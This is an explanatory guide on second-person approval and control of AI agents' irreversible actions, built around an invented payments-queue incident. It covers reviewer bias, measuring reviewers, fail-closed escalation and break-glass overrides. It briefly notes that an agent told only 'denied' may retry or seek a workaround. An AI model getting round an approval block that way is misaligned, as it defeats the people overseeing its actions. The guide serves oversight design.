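A company designing its approval records can start from those in existing products. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes a record for requests to access a customer's resources, with fields for the resource, the reason, the time of the request, the requested expiry and the decision. LaunchDarkly's *Get approval request for a flag* describes a record for changes to software features, which includes the exact instructions the system will apply, every review and any conflicting requests. AWS recommends logging when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer responded. Tsipursky would also keep the version of the request that the reviewer saw.

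The record should keep the decision separate from the result, because an approved action can still fail. Stripe has separate events for a reviewer's approval, a successful action and a failed action. The approval system, not the agent, should write the record.

The specialist opens the request at 02:22 and confirms that the queue still contains the same 3,100 payments. They then compare the entries with the bank's confirmations. For 2,788 entries, the bank has already completed a matching payment. For the other 312, it has no record of one, so these may be real payments that customers are still waiting for. The specialist returns the request. The ordinary record looks like this (again, the details are invented):

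| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 4471, first version |
| Requester | Operations agent, with its credential and model version |
| First controller | On-call engineer, approved at 02:17 |
| Exact action | Delete 3,100 listed payments from "payouts-retry", with the hash of the list |
| Reason for review | Irreversible deletion of unprocessed payments, with the version of the rule |
| Request shown | Saved copy of the text and evidence |
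| Second controller | Payment operations specialist, with the method they used to log in |
| Times | Sent 02:19, opened 02:22, decided 02:33 |
| Expiry | 02:49, or earlier if the queue changes |
| Decision | Returned |
| Reviewer's reason | 312 entries have no bank confirmation |
| Result | Not executed, queue unchanged |

If the specialist had approved the request, the last field would record the time of execution, the number of payments deleted and any error. An override needs a fuller record because someone has to judge later whether it was justified.

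The agent now proposes deleting only the 2,788 confirmed duplicates and leaving the other 312 payments in the queue. This action has a different hash, so the engineer's first approval doesn't cover it. The engineer approves the new request at 02:41, and the software sends it to the specialist.

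## Testing whether second reviews catch errors

The payment operations specialist noticed 312 doubtful payments that the on-call engineer had missed, but one case doesn't show that second reviews usually work. In some experiments on similar checks, a second person found many more errors, while in others the second person made no measurable difference.

### Trusting the automated system

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of error that result from it. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. They make a *commission error* when they follow a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it.

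In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

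The aid was still useful, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A reviewer faces the same difficulty with an agent that is usually right, because agreeing with it will mostly be correct.

A second experiment tested whether a partner helps. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. Both members of a pair monitored the instruments, but only the pilot could respond to events, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. On average, students made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each kind. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. Skitka also published a journal article on this question, *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

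The second experiment tested some possible remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Telling students that they must verify each instruction had no significant effect either. Explaining omission and commission errors to them in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but didn't reduce omission errors.

An approval screen that says "please check carefully" is therefore unlikely to help much. The result for pairs is less relevant to second controllers, because the co-pilot couldn't stop the pilot from acting and both had only seconds to react to the same display. A second controller can delay a deletion for several minutes and look at records that the engineer never opened.

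### Relying on the other reviewer

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, found this effect among 36 people who monitored an automated process in a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two similar experiments, in which people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Two partners together found no more failures than one person did. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, the loss disappeared and pairs did better than individuals.

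Those partners watched the process at the same time, whereas a second controller usually decides after the first. Checks in sequence have given better results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 60 people searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rare, hidden letter E. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs whose members couldn't see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than the 65% that Cymek calculated for two independent people. Pairs also raised more false alarms, three on average compared with 1.6 for people working alone. Cymek formed the pairs by combining the results of people who believed they had a partner but didn't actually work with one.

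In a follow-up with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, although targets remained. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. But in the last quarter they found about as many targets as people working alone, and pairs found 67% of targets.

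This result weakens the case for hiding the engineer's decision from the specialist. But in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, inspectors also had other tasks, and those who saw a reliable colleague's results checked much less and missed more faults. A reviewer on a busy shift is probably more like these inspectors, so hiding the decision still seems sensible.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) used a robot as the first inspector, which makes it a closer parallel to checking an agent's work. Forty-two students looked for defects on images of circuit boards, and half received boards on which the robot had already marked about 95% of the defects. The robot missed five, all in the last quarter of the session. Students who checked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2.

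The students who worked with the robot still examined almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. They seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them. A company that only logged which records its reviewers opened, and for how long, would not have seen a problem with these students' work.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require nurses to have a colleague check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital.

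*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a later review, found that nurses complied with the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the other checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, for instance when the first nurse read out the dose and the second agreed. Westbrook and colleagues call such checks "primed". Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

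Westbrook and colleagues also found that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. Those nurses may have noticed something odd and wanted a real second opinion. Because the study was observational, the doses may also have differed in other ways.

The wider evidence is limited. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, and only one of the three high-quality studies showed fewer errors. Patient Safety Solutions notes that ten of the 13 were observational. Another review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, suggests that the result may be disappointing partly because some studies didn't define double-checking clearly or report how often nurses did it.

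An older study cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* did find a benefit, with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines under double-checking and 2.98 under single-checking. At that rate, preventing one error takes about 1,160 double-checks, or roughly 124 hours of work if each takes 6.4 minutes. That is a lot of time to spend preventing a harmless error, but the labor costs far less than a $200,000 deletion.

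In both medication double-checks and agent approvals, two people in turn judge one specific action. The main lesson for companies is that staff can follow a two-person rule almost perfectly while making very few independent checks. The error rates don't transfer to agent approvals, because a nurse can compare a dose with a doctor's written order, while the specialist has no document that specifies which payments the agent should delete.

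### People supervising AI agents

In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, testers who had already answered many permission prompts blocked far fewer dangerous commands than testers early in a session. This fits *habituation*, in which people respond less to something as they see it more often, but testers may also have been tired or have come to trust the agent after watching it work.

Better information helps, but volunteers still approved some harmful requests with the best approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested. Half the requests in that experiment were harmful. Real reviewers might see one harmful request in 500, and Cymek cites research showing that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

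Both studies tested one person approving an agent's actions, not two people in sequence. The closest evidence on pairs comes from the work on inspectors and nurses.

### Why a high approval rate does not prove carelessness

If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.8% of requests, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will approve 100%. In a month with 640 requests, the two would differ by about one refusal.

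OpenAI's AI approver, Auto-review, approved nearly all real requests but denied most of the synthetic harmful ones, which shows that a reviewer can approve most requests and still catch most harmful ones. In Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which is alarming because the researchers knew every one should have been blocked.

A high refusal rate is no better as proof of care. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, d the catch rate, and w the share of sound requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Then

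refusal rate = q × d + (1 − q) × w

If 0.2% of requests are harmful (q = 0.002) and reviewers refuse 5% of sound requests (w = 0.05), reviewers who catch 90% of harmful requests will refuse about 33 out of 640 requests, while those who catch 10% will refuse about 32. Nearly all the refusals are of sound requests, so the total is almost useless for estimating the catch rate.

### Signs and remedies

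Each of the three mechanisms has signs that a company can look for, though none of them is conclusive.

| Mechanism | Visible sign | Remedy | Support for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers approve requests without opening the records behind the agent's claims | Teach reviewers about omission and commission errors, using the agent's past mistakes | Limited: one experiment with students, where it reduced only commission errors |
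| Relying on the other reviewer | A reviewer opens fewer records when a trusted colleague has already approved | Tell each reviewer how many errors they personally caught and missed | Moderate: laboratory experiments on shared monitoring, but none on agent approvals |
| Habituation | The catch rate falls as the number of requests in a shift rises | Send reviewers fewer requests, and mix in planted cases | Limited: plausible from Anthropic's data, and baggage screeners use planted images |

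The feedback has to be about each reviewer's own results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful pilots already. A memo reminding reviewers that they are responsible is therefore a poor substitute for telling each reviewer how many planted cases they missed, such as four of their last ten.

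### Measuring reviewers during normal work

To find out what reviewers catch on an ordinary shift, not just in a qualifying test, the company needs to measure at least four things.

The most important measure is the share of planted faulty requests that reviewers catch. These requests are mixed in with real ones and look the same. The company should tell reviewers that it plants requests, but not which ones. The system that executes actions must keep a list of the planted requests and block them even if a reviewer approves them, and someone should test that block before relying on it. The engineer named on a planted request has to know about it, because the reviewer may call with a question. The company should not plant requests during an incident, when delays do more harm. It can use drills to measure how reviewers perform under that pressure.

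Planting cases also changes how reviewers work. Airports add fake threats to X-ray images partly because screeners detect more real threats when they see threats more often. If a company plants 40 cases among 640 real requests, of which perhaps one is harmful, nearly every fault a reviewer sees will be planted. The measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues.

*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, shows why the company should also record what reviewers did. Participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards, but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check.

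The second measure is the refusal rate. IMDA recommends tracking the *override rate*, or how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The total is a poor measure of the catch rate, so the company should also sort refusals by reason. A refusal because 312 payments have no bank confirmation is evidence of a real check, unlike one for a missing ticket number.

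IMDA also advises looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. Some will differ by chance. If ten equally careful reviewers each decide 60 requests and refuse 9% on average, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of them will refuse one request or none. An unusual refusal rate alone therefore justifies reading some of that reviewer's decisions, but not suspending the reviewer.

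Decision time is the third measure. IMDA says that shorter response times may indicate automation bias or review fatigue. The company should time each decision from when the reviewer opens the request and compare that with how long it takes to read the request and check the evidence. If a request takes two minutes to read, a reviewer who approves it after 15 seconds has not read all of it.

A very short review time is good evidence that someone skipped a check, but a normal time doesn't show that they made one. In Cymek's first mammogram experiment, people sped up from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds per image with no significant drop in the targets they found. The students who checked circuit boards after the robot didn't rush, yet they still missed more defects.

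The last measure is later reversals, meaning approved actions that staff had to undo or compensate for. These are errors with real consequences, but the count is always incomplete because nobody can reverse a permanent deletion, and a customer may take weeks to report a missing payment. The company should therefore include complaints and bank corrections, and wait perhaps 60 days before treating a month's figure as final. It should also count refused requests that someone later approved unchanged, because many of those refusals were probably wrong.

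### A month in which refusals look healthy

In the month before the queue got stuck, the payments company's second controllers produced these figures, all of them invented:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests decided | 640 |
| Refused or returned | 58 (9%) |
| Median decision time | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Approved actions later reversed | 3 of 582 (0.5%) |
| Planted cases caught | 14 of 40 (35%) |

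The last row shows that reviewers missed 26 of the 40 planted cases. By the interval calculation from the qualifying test, the true catch rate is probably between 22% and 50%. The other rows alone would probably satisfy a manager, because reviewers refuse about one request in 11, take more than two minutes over each decision and rarely approve something that staff later reverse.

The reasons for the refusals explain part of the difference. Of the 58 refusals, 44 were for gaps in the form, such as a missing ticket number, and nine were for requests that repeated an earlier one. The reviewer had found something wrong with the action itself in only five cases.

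The decision times also look too short for the work involved. A typical request has 350 words, which take about a minute and a half to read. Comparing its claims with the ledger takes at least another four minutes, so a reviewer who decides in two minutes and 20 seconds has usually read the request without checking its claims. According to the logs, reviewers opened the underlying records for only 186 of the 640 requests.

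The test used four kinds of planted case, with ten of each. Two kinds had faults visible in the request, and reviewers caught six of the ten cases in which the target's name was slightly wrong and five of the ten that nobody had authorised. The other two kinds had faults that a reviewer could find only by opening the records, and reviewers caught three of those 20 cases. In two of the three, the records contradicted the agent's claim, and in the third, the facts had changed since the agent wrote the request.

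The company could change the approval screen so that the reviewer must enter a figure from the ledger, such as the number of payments with a bank confirmation, before approving. Similarly, IMDA suggests requiring reviewers to write a justification before approving or rejecting a high-risk action. A justification is easier to fake, because a reviewer can type "checked, looks fine" without opening the ledger. Neither idea has experimental support in the studies described here, so the company should treat the change as a trial and measure the result.

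An organization should not assume that a small increase in caught errors means its reviewers have improved. If they catch 14 of 40 planted cases one month and 18 of 40 the next, the difference could easily be chance, but an increase to 26 probably isn't.

### The objection that second review is mostly ceremony

Critics argue that a second approval mostly creates the appearance of control. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls people who approve an agent's work without the time, context or expertise to judge it "merely the loop's decorative trim". It recommends checking random samples outside the normal review queue and auditing for cases where the agent got the right answer for the wrong reason.

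The hospital evidence supports the critics. Nurses followed the rule and spent more than six minutes on each check, but primed checks did not measurably reduce errors. Human oversight of AI agents can also be expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

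The best reply to the hospital study is that only about 1% of the checks it tested were independent, so it provides little evidence about what a proper second check can do. In Cymek's mammogram experiments, where both people searched the images themselves, pairs found far more targets than individuals. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, agrees in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that there are few high-quality studies, but still recommends double-checks if hospitals use them judiciously.

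In Skitka's results, explaining the typical errors reduced commission errors by about a third, although simple instructions to verify did not help. The commentary on Mondaq is therefore also too pessimistic when it argues that better training cannot overcome automation bias.

This reply only helps a company that can show its reviewers really do check. On the earlier figures, a second review of a $200,000 deletion pays for itself if reviewers catch more than 12.5% of harmful requests ($50 / (0.002 × $200,000)). The payments company's reviewers caught 35% overall, which is poor but enough. For faults hidden in the records, such as the agent's claim about duplicates in the stuck queue, they caught three out of 20. The interval for that rate is 5% to 36%, which includes 12.5%, so the company can't tell whether reviewing for these faults is worth the cost.

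A company may want a second approval even if reviewers rarely refuse anything. According to the Business Times piece, a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability if the bank can explain which risk it controls. For example, an engineer who wants to destroy evidence would need someone else to approve the deletion. The requirement is a weak deterrent if the engineer knows reviewers seldom open the ledger. If the catch rate stays low after several attempts to raise it, the company should prohibit the action or make it reversible instead of continuing to require second approvals.

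### The specialist's own figures

The specialist who returned the deletion was given seven of the month's planted cases and caught four, compared with 18 out of 20 in August. The company can't conclude from this that the specialist has become less careful, because the confidence interval for four out of seven runs from 25% to 84% and overlaps with the interval for August. The specialist also opened the underlying records for nine requests in ten, far more often than their colleagues, so the company should leave their qualification in place and keep measuring.

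The request the software sends the reviewer at 02:41 is a new version of one they have already checked. They know what the answer should be, and the agent appears to have done what they asked, so they might approve it without looking at the list again. None of last month's planted cases was a resubmission. The company should include some next month, with one or two payments on the list that the reviewer had told the agent to leave alone.

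## What to do when no second controller answers

The new request reaches the payment operations specialist at 02:41, and they don't open it. The on-call engineer can't tell whether the specialist is away from their desk, busy with another problem or unaware of the notification. (The new details in this example are invented.)

### Why silence is not consent

An approval is useful because a qualified person has looked at the action and found nothing wrong. Silence doesn't show that anyone has looked. A reviewer who hasn't answered may be asleep, or may be halfway through the ledger and about to refuse.

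Suppose a reviewer answers in time for 70% of requests and catches 60% of the harmful ones they review. If silence counts as approval, the company stops 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of harmful requests. If silence counts as denial, the company also stops the 30% that nobody answered, for a total of 72%. Counting silence as approval could also let an engineer acting in bad faith avoid review by filing the request when they know no reviewer is available.

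AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, which covers changes to agents themselves, allows automatic approval of low-risk changes after a timeout. That is reasonable where automated tests would have been enough anyway, but they are not enough for any action in the two-approval tier.

Blocking also delays valid requests, and AWS warns that staff may bypass the process if a change waits several days for an approver. The company therefore needs a plan for what happens after a request is blocked.

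### The order of response

The payments company could use this order:

1. Fail closed. The software blocks the deletion from the moment the agent proposes it, so nobody has to do anything to stop it.
2. Put the system in a safe holding state, in which waiting does as little harm as possible.
3. Call the deputy whom the roster names for that shift and type of action.
4. Escalate to another qualified team, such as treasury staff in a different office.
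5. Take a reversible step that the company has already authorised, such as keeping the queue paused for longer.
6. Consider a break-glass override if waiting would still do serious harm.

The deputy and the other team must meet the same standards of competence and independence as the specialist. The software should choose whom to call, because an engineer who picks the deputy can pick a lenient one.

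AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends time limits after which a request goes to secondary reviewers or the system falls back to a safe default. Without time limits, an agent can stall indefinitely. AWS also lists escalation to management as an option in its guidance on critical decisions. A manager can help find a reviewer, but waiting from 02:17 to 03:00 does not make the head of engineering more qualified to approve the deletion.

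The wait before calling the next person should be much shorter than the time before the request expires. Fireblocks, which provides software for holding digital assets, lets approvals by an administrators' group wait seven days, according to its *Approval and signing notification expiration*, and Stripe allows 14 days. Meow's requests expire at 4:00 a.m. Eastern Time the next day, according to its *When do payment approval requests expire?*, so that nobody who takes over an approver's account finds old requests still open. A payment filed at 23:50 therefore gets just over four hours. The payments company gives each of three contacts ten minutes, which uses up the 30 minutes a request can wait.

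### Designing a safe holding state

Stopping an agent partway through a job can leave the system in a worse state than finishing the job or never starting it. If an agent is moving payments between two queues and stops after copying them but before removing the originals, customers could be paid twice. The company should require approval before the first step after which stopping would be unsafe.

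Revoking the agent's credentials may not help, because it doesn't cancel a request the agent has already sent to another service, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out. The paper recommends keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorisation behind it until the outcome is clear.

Credentials and sessions can also expire during the wait. In one AWS runtime, an agent that blocks its own health checks while waiting loses its session after 15 minutes, which is half the time the payments company allows for a decision. The approval system should therefore fetch a fresh credential only when it executes the stored action. Surapani and colleagues note that renewing an expired credential doesn't by itself re-establish what the agent was using it for.

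Queues may also keep growing. A hypothetical queue with room for 5,000 more payments that gains 20 a minute will be full in four hours and ten minutes, and the system may then start to reject new payments. The company should know in advance how long its queue would take to fill and set an alert well before then.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives a useful specification for a hold. The system records what is missing, which event will end the wait, the deadline, and what happens if the deadline passes. At the deadline, the system can deny the request, escalate it or leave it unresolved, but it can't run the action. When the wait ends, the system repeats every check, because someone may have withdrawn a permission during the wait.

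Holding the deletion is dangerous because the queue's pause ends automatically at 04:00, and the system would then pay all 3,100 entries, including the 2,788 duplicates. To find such problems in advance, the company could leave a harmless request unanswered for several hours in a test system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, similarly recommend injecting delayed responses and service failures to see whether a system recovers.

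### Doing the work by hand

Sometimes the safest response is for staff to take over the agent's task. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written manual procedures that state:

- when to start using them
- each step and the credentials it needs
- primary and backup contacts
- how long the work should take
- when to return to the agent

Staff should talk through the procedures every quarter and carry them out in a test environment twice a year. They also need offline copies, because they can't open a procedure stored in a system that is down.

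Despite the title, these manual procedures apply when an agent fails, not when an approval is missing. They must require the same second approval, because an engineer who deletes a queue by hand does the same damage as an agent would. Without that requirement, doing the work by hand would be the easiest way around the rule.

### Absence and refusal

A refusal is a decision by someone who was available. If the specialist refuses the deletion, the engineer may not call the deputy in the hope of a different answer. The software therefore has to distinguish several situations:

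| State of the request | What it means | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Not delivered | The notification failed | Call by phone |
| Delivered but not opened | The reviewer may be absent | Send a reminder, then call the deputy |
| Opened but not decided | The reviewer may be checking | Ask whether they need more time |
| Returned | The reviewer wants a change | Revise the request and send it back to them |
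| Refused | The reviewer decided against it | Stop |
| Expired | Nobody decided | Keep the hold and follow the order of response |

A reviewer might also answer late. If the deputy approves the deletion and the specialist refuses it before it runs, the refusal should win.

Some products treat silence as refusal. AWS's Multi-party approval service holds sensitive cloud operations until enough people approve them, and "Non-responses count as rejections" (*How Multi-party approval works*). This keeps the operation from running, but the records should still distinguish a missing response from an actual rejection. AWS's monthly report counts expired requests separately (*Team health for Multi-party approval*).

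Counting expired requests as refusals would also distort the company's measurements. Last month, reviewers refused or returned 58 of 640 requests. If another 32 had expired without review and the company had counted them as refusals, the rate would have risen from 9% to 13%.

The agent also needs to be told why its action was blocked. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) warns that an agent told only "denied" may retry or look for a workaround. He draws on building one harness, the program that runs an agent's tools, and manually testing others. The message should state whether a person refused or nobody was present, and that the action did not happen. Joshi leaves open whether agents will still retry in a different form, so the block can't depend on the message.

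He also describes a request that was open when the program restarted. The program returned "cancel" as it shut down, and the system treated this as a refusal. By contrast, four of the five harnesses he compared on this point wait indefinitely for an answer.

### How many reviewers are enough

If each reviewer answers in time with probability 0.7, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers answers is

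1 − (1 − 0.7)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently answers 70% of requests, at least one of two reviewers will answer 91% of them, and at least one of three will answer 97.3%. Even with three reviewers, a company with 40 requests a day would have about one a day that nobody answers.

The formula works only if the reviewers' absences are independent, and often they are not. Suppose each of the three reviewers answers 90% of requests by day but 30% at night, and a third of requests come at night. Each still answers 70% overall. At least one of them answers 99.9% of daytime requests, but only 65.7% of nighttime requests. Public holidays have the same effect when all the reviewers live in the same country.

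An outage in a shared system can block every controller at once. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, protects its own systems with its own products. It acknowledged that a network-wide outage could therefore cut staff off from the tools they need to fix the network, and that only a handful of people used to have emergency access.

Suppose a shared problem keeps all reviewers from answering one time in ten, while each still answers 70% of requests overall:

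| Reviewers | Cover with independent absences | Cover with the shared problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 86% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 89% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 90% |

The company can't raise cover above 90%, however many reviewers it adds. A reviewer in another time zone who uses a separate login system and phone network would help more than a fourth person on the same team.

The company should test whether second controllers respond to requests. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends sending a test request every 90 days to check that approvers are active and reachable. A test during working hours reveals who has left the company, but the company also needs tests at night and on holidays to check that someone responds at those times.

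### When the reviewer is present but has no time

Forty requests a day at 12 minutes each take 480 minutes, which fills an eight-hour shift. The reviewer has no time for a break, a phone call or a request that takes half an hour, and any delay pushes back every later request.

Waiting becomes a problem well before the shift is full. In a simple queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is

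ρ / (1 − ρ) × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With 20 requests a day, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 12 minutes. With 32 requests, the average wait is 48 minutes, longer than the payments company lets a request wait. With 36, it is 108 minutes, and with 40 the queue grows without limit. To keep the average wait to ten minutes, the company could send one reviewer only about 18 requests a shift. These are long-run averages, so waits in a single shift could be shorter or longer.

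Returned requests add to the load. If 9% of reviews end with a return and the agent resubmits each time, 40 original requests become about 44 reviews, or almost nine hours of work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this repeat work and shows that AI can reduce human time per task while lengthening the average wait.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping each reviewer's workload. An organisation plots daily workload against missed defects and wrong approvals, then sets the cap below the point where errors begin to rise. Requests above the cap wait, so the company must add reviewers, narrow the two-approval tier or pause the agent's less urgent work. Reviewing faster would bring back the unread approvals that the company found with its planted cases. A separate queue for urgent requests needs its own limit, or it will back up too.

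### Organisations with one qualified person

Consider a wholesaler with eight employees, where only the bookkeeper can judge a payment. If the bookkeeper also supervises the agent, the wholesaler has no second controller at any hour. It has four options:

- An outside reviewer, such as its accountancy firm. The reviewer needs read access to the records, a test on the relevant payments and an agreed response time. This makes sense for a few large payments a month but not for an agent that works all night.
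- A delay period. The bookkeeper approves a payment, waits 24 hours and must then confirm it again. This helps with tiredness and pressure, and gives a supplier time to confirm its bank details. It doesn't help if the bookkeeper is dishonest or keeps relying on the same wrong information. The payment must not go out automatically after the delay, because then silence would count as consent.
- A lower limit on the agent's powers. If the agent can pay only existing suppliers, up to $2,000 a day in total, the wholesaler may be able to absorb the worst loss.
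- No agent for that task. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from four other countries advise organisations to consider alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. The bookkeeper would still be working alone, but would see every payment.

The lower limit is the best first measure because it works even when nobody is watching. The wholesaler can then have an outside reviewer check payments above that limit.

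A two-person rule can also lock out an organisation that has too few people. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, a team with too few active approvers can't approve operations or changes to its own membership. A small organisation should set up a way to recover before it turns the rule on.

### The call list at the payments company

The deputy and the other office were not among the people the company considered at 02:17, because it calls them only when the first reviewer doesn't answer. The night so far looks like this:

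| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:17 | The agent proposes both actions, and the engineer approves them. The restart runs, and the software blocks the deletion. |
| 02:33 | The specialist returns the deletion because 312 payments are unconfirmed. This is a decision, so the software calls nobody else. |
| 02:41 | The engineer approves the new request for 2,788 payments, and the software sends it to the specialist. |
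| 02:46 | The request is still unopened. The software sends a reminder, and the engineer calls the specialist's desk without success. |
| 02:51 | The software calls the deputy, a treasury specialist on standby at home. Nobody picks up. |
| 03:01 | The software calls the treasury team in another office, which is closed for a public holiday. |
| 03:11 | The request expires with no decision. |

The new request leaves out the 312 payments the specialist objected to, but it still needs approval because the specialist has not seen the new list and the agent may have put a wrong payment on it. The head of engineering, who is still awake, offers to approve the deletion instead, but the software rejects the offer because they have not qualified as a reviewer.

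At 03:14, the engineer extends the queue's pause from 04:00 to 08:00, a reversible step that the company lets on-call engineers take alone. Two qualified reviewers start work at 06:00. Until someone removes the duplicates, staff can't restart the queue to send any real payments among the 312 entries, and the oldest entry has been waiting since 23:52. If the engineer believes the affected customers can't wait until 06:00, the only step left is to ask for an override.

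## When a break-glass override is justified

At 03:16, the on-call engineer asks for a break-glass override so that the agent can delete the 2,788 duplicates before the next reviewers start at 06:00. An override makes sense only when waiting is more dangerous than acting without a review. Several US emergency rules are meant to define when that is the case, although they were not written for AI agents.

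### Four official rules for emergencies

A US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how staff may run the reactor. The regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets the plant depart from them in an emergency without asking the regulator first, if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this exception in its staff guide, *Enforcement Manual Appendix F Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023).

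Under paragraph (y) of the same regulation, at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure, according to the NRC's draft *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008). If someone higher in the chain of command is available, the decision passes to them, even if they hold no operator's licence. A template that plants used for their security plans called for both people to agree, which the NRC allows but does not require.

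*§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, in the eCFR (a continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations), gives plants licensed under the newer Part 53 a parallel exception. It applies only if there is no "immediately apparent" action that would follow the rules and adequately protect the public, and approval must come before the departure. For departures under 50.54(x), a reporting rule in the eCFR requires the plant to notify the NRC within one hour.

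Pilots have more freedom. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any general flight rule, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency", according to eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. *Emergency Procedures* (2015), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

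HIPAA, the US law on health information, has looser rules. Organisations it covers must have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health records during an emergency, but eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* doesn't define an emergency or specify who may declare one.

Control AC-3(10) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is the closest match to proceeding without a second approval, because it covers overrides of automated access controls. NIST says an override may be needed, for example, when there is a threat to human life or an event that threatens the organisation's ability to carry out critical missions or business functions.

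| Rule | Trigger | Who may decide | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Immediate action needed to protect public health and safety | A licensed senior operator or someone more senior | The plant notifies the NRC within one hour |
| Pilots, 14 CFR 91.3 | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | The pilot in command | The pilot sends a written report if the FAA requests one |
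| Health records, 45 CFR 164.312 | An emergency, not further defined | Not specified | Systems record activity, and the organisation examines it |
| Computer systems, NIST AC-3(10) | Conditions that the organisation defines | Roles that the organisation defines | The organisation audits the override |

The pilot's exception is broad because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its pilot waits for a colleague's approval. A payments company can usually pause a queue, so it should follow the nuclear rule and first look for an action within the rules. It can also adopt the pilot rule's limit on how far to deviate. The health rule is a weaker guide to deletions because it concerns obtaining records, and opening the wrong record doesn't destroy it.

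Each of these exceptions depends on an emergency. The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification instead allows exemptions for entire fields, such as law enforcement.

### Five conditions for an override

For an AI agent's action, these rules suggest five conditions. An override should meet all of them:

1. Serious harm is imminent.
2. No qualified second controller can decide in time to prevent it.
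3. No safer or reversible action would prevent most of it.
4. The proposed action is the smallest one that is enough.
5. An authorised human makes the decision, never the agent.

The company should define "serious" in advance. The payments company's threshold is a likely loss of $50,000 in the next hour, or any danger to a person. (The new figures and events in this example are invented.) AWS recommends equally concrete triggers for switching from a failed agent to manual work, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that operators don't lose time debating whether to switch.

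The engineer's request at 03:16 does not meet the threshold for an override. The queue is paused until 08:00, so nobody will receive a duplicate payment before then. At worst, 312 customers will get their money late, which would cost $6,240 in compensation at $20 each. The deletion therefore has to wait for the reviewers at 06:00.

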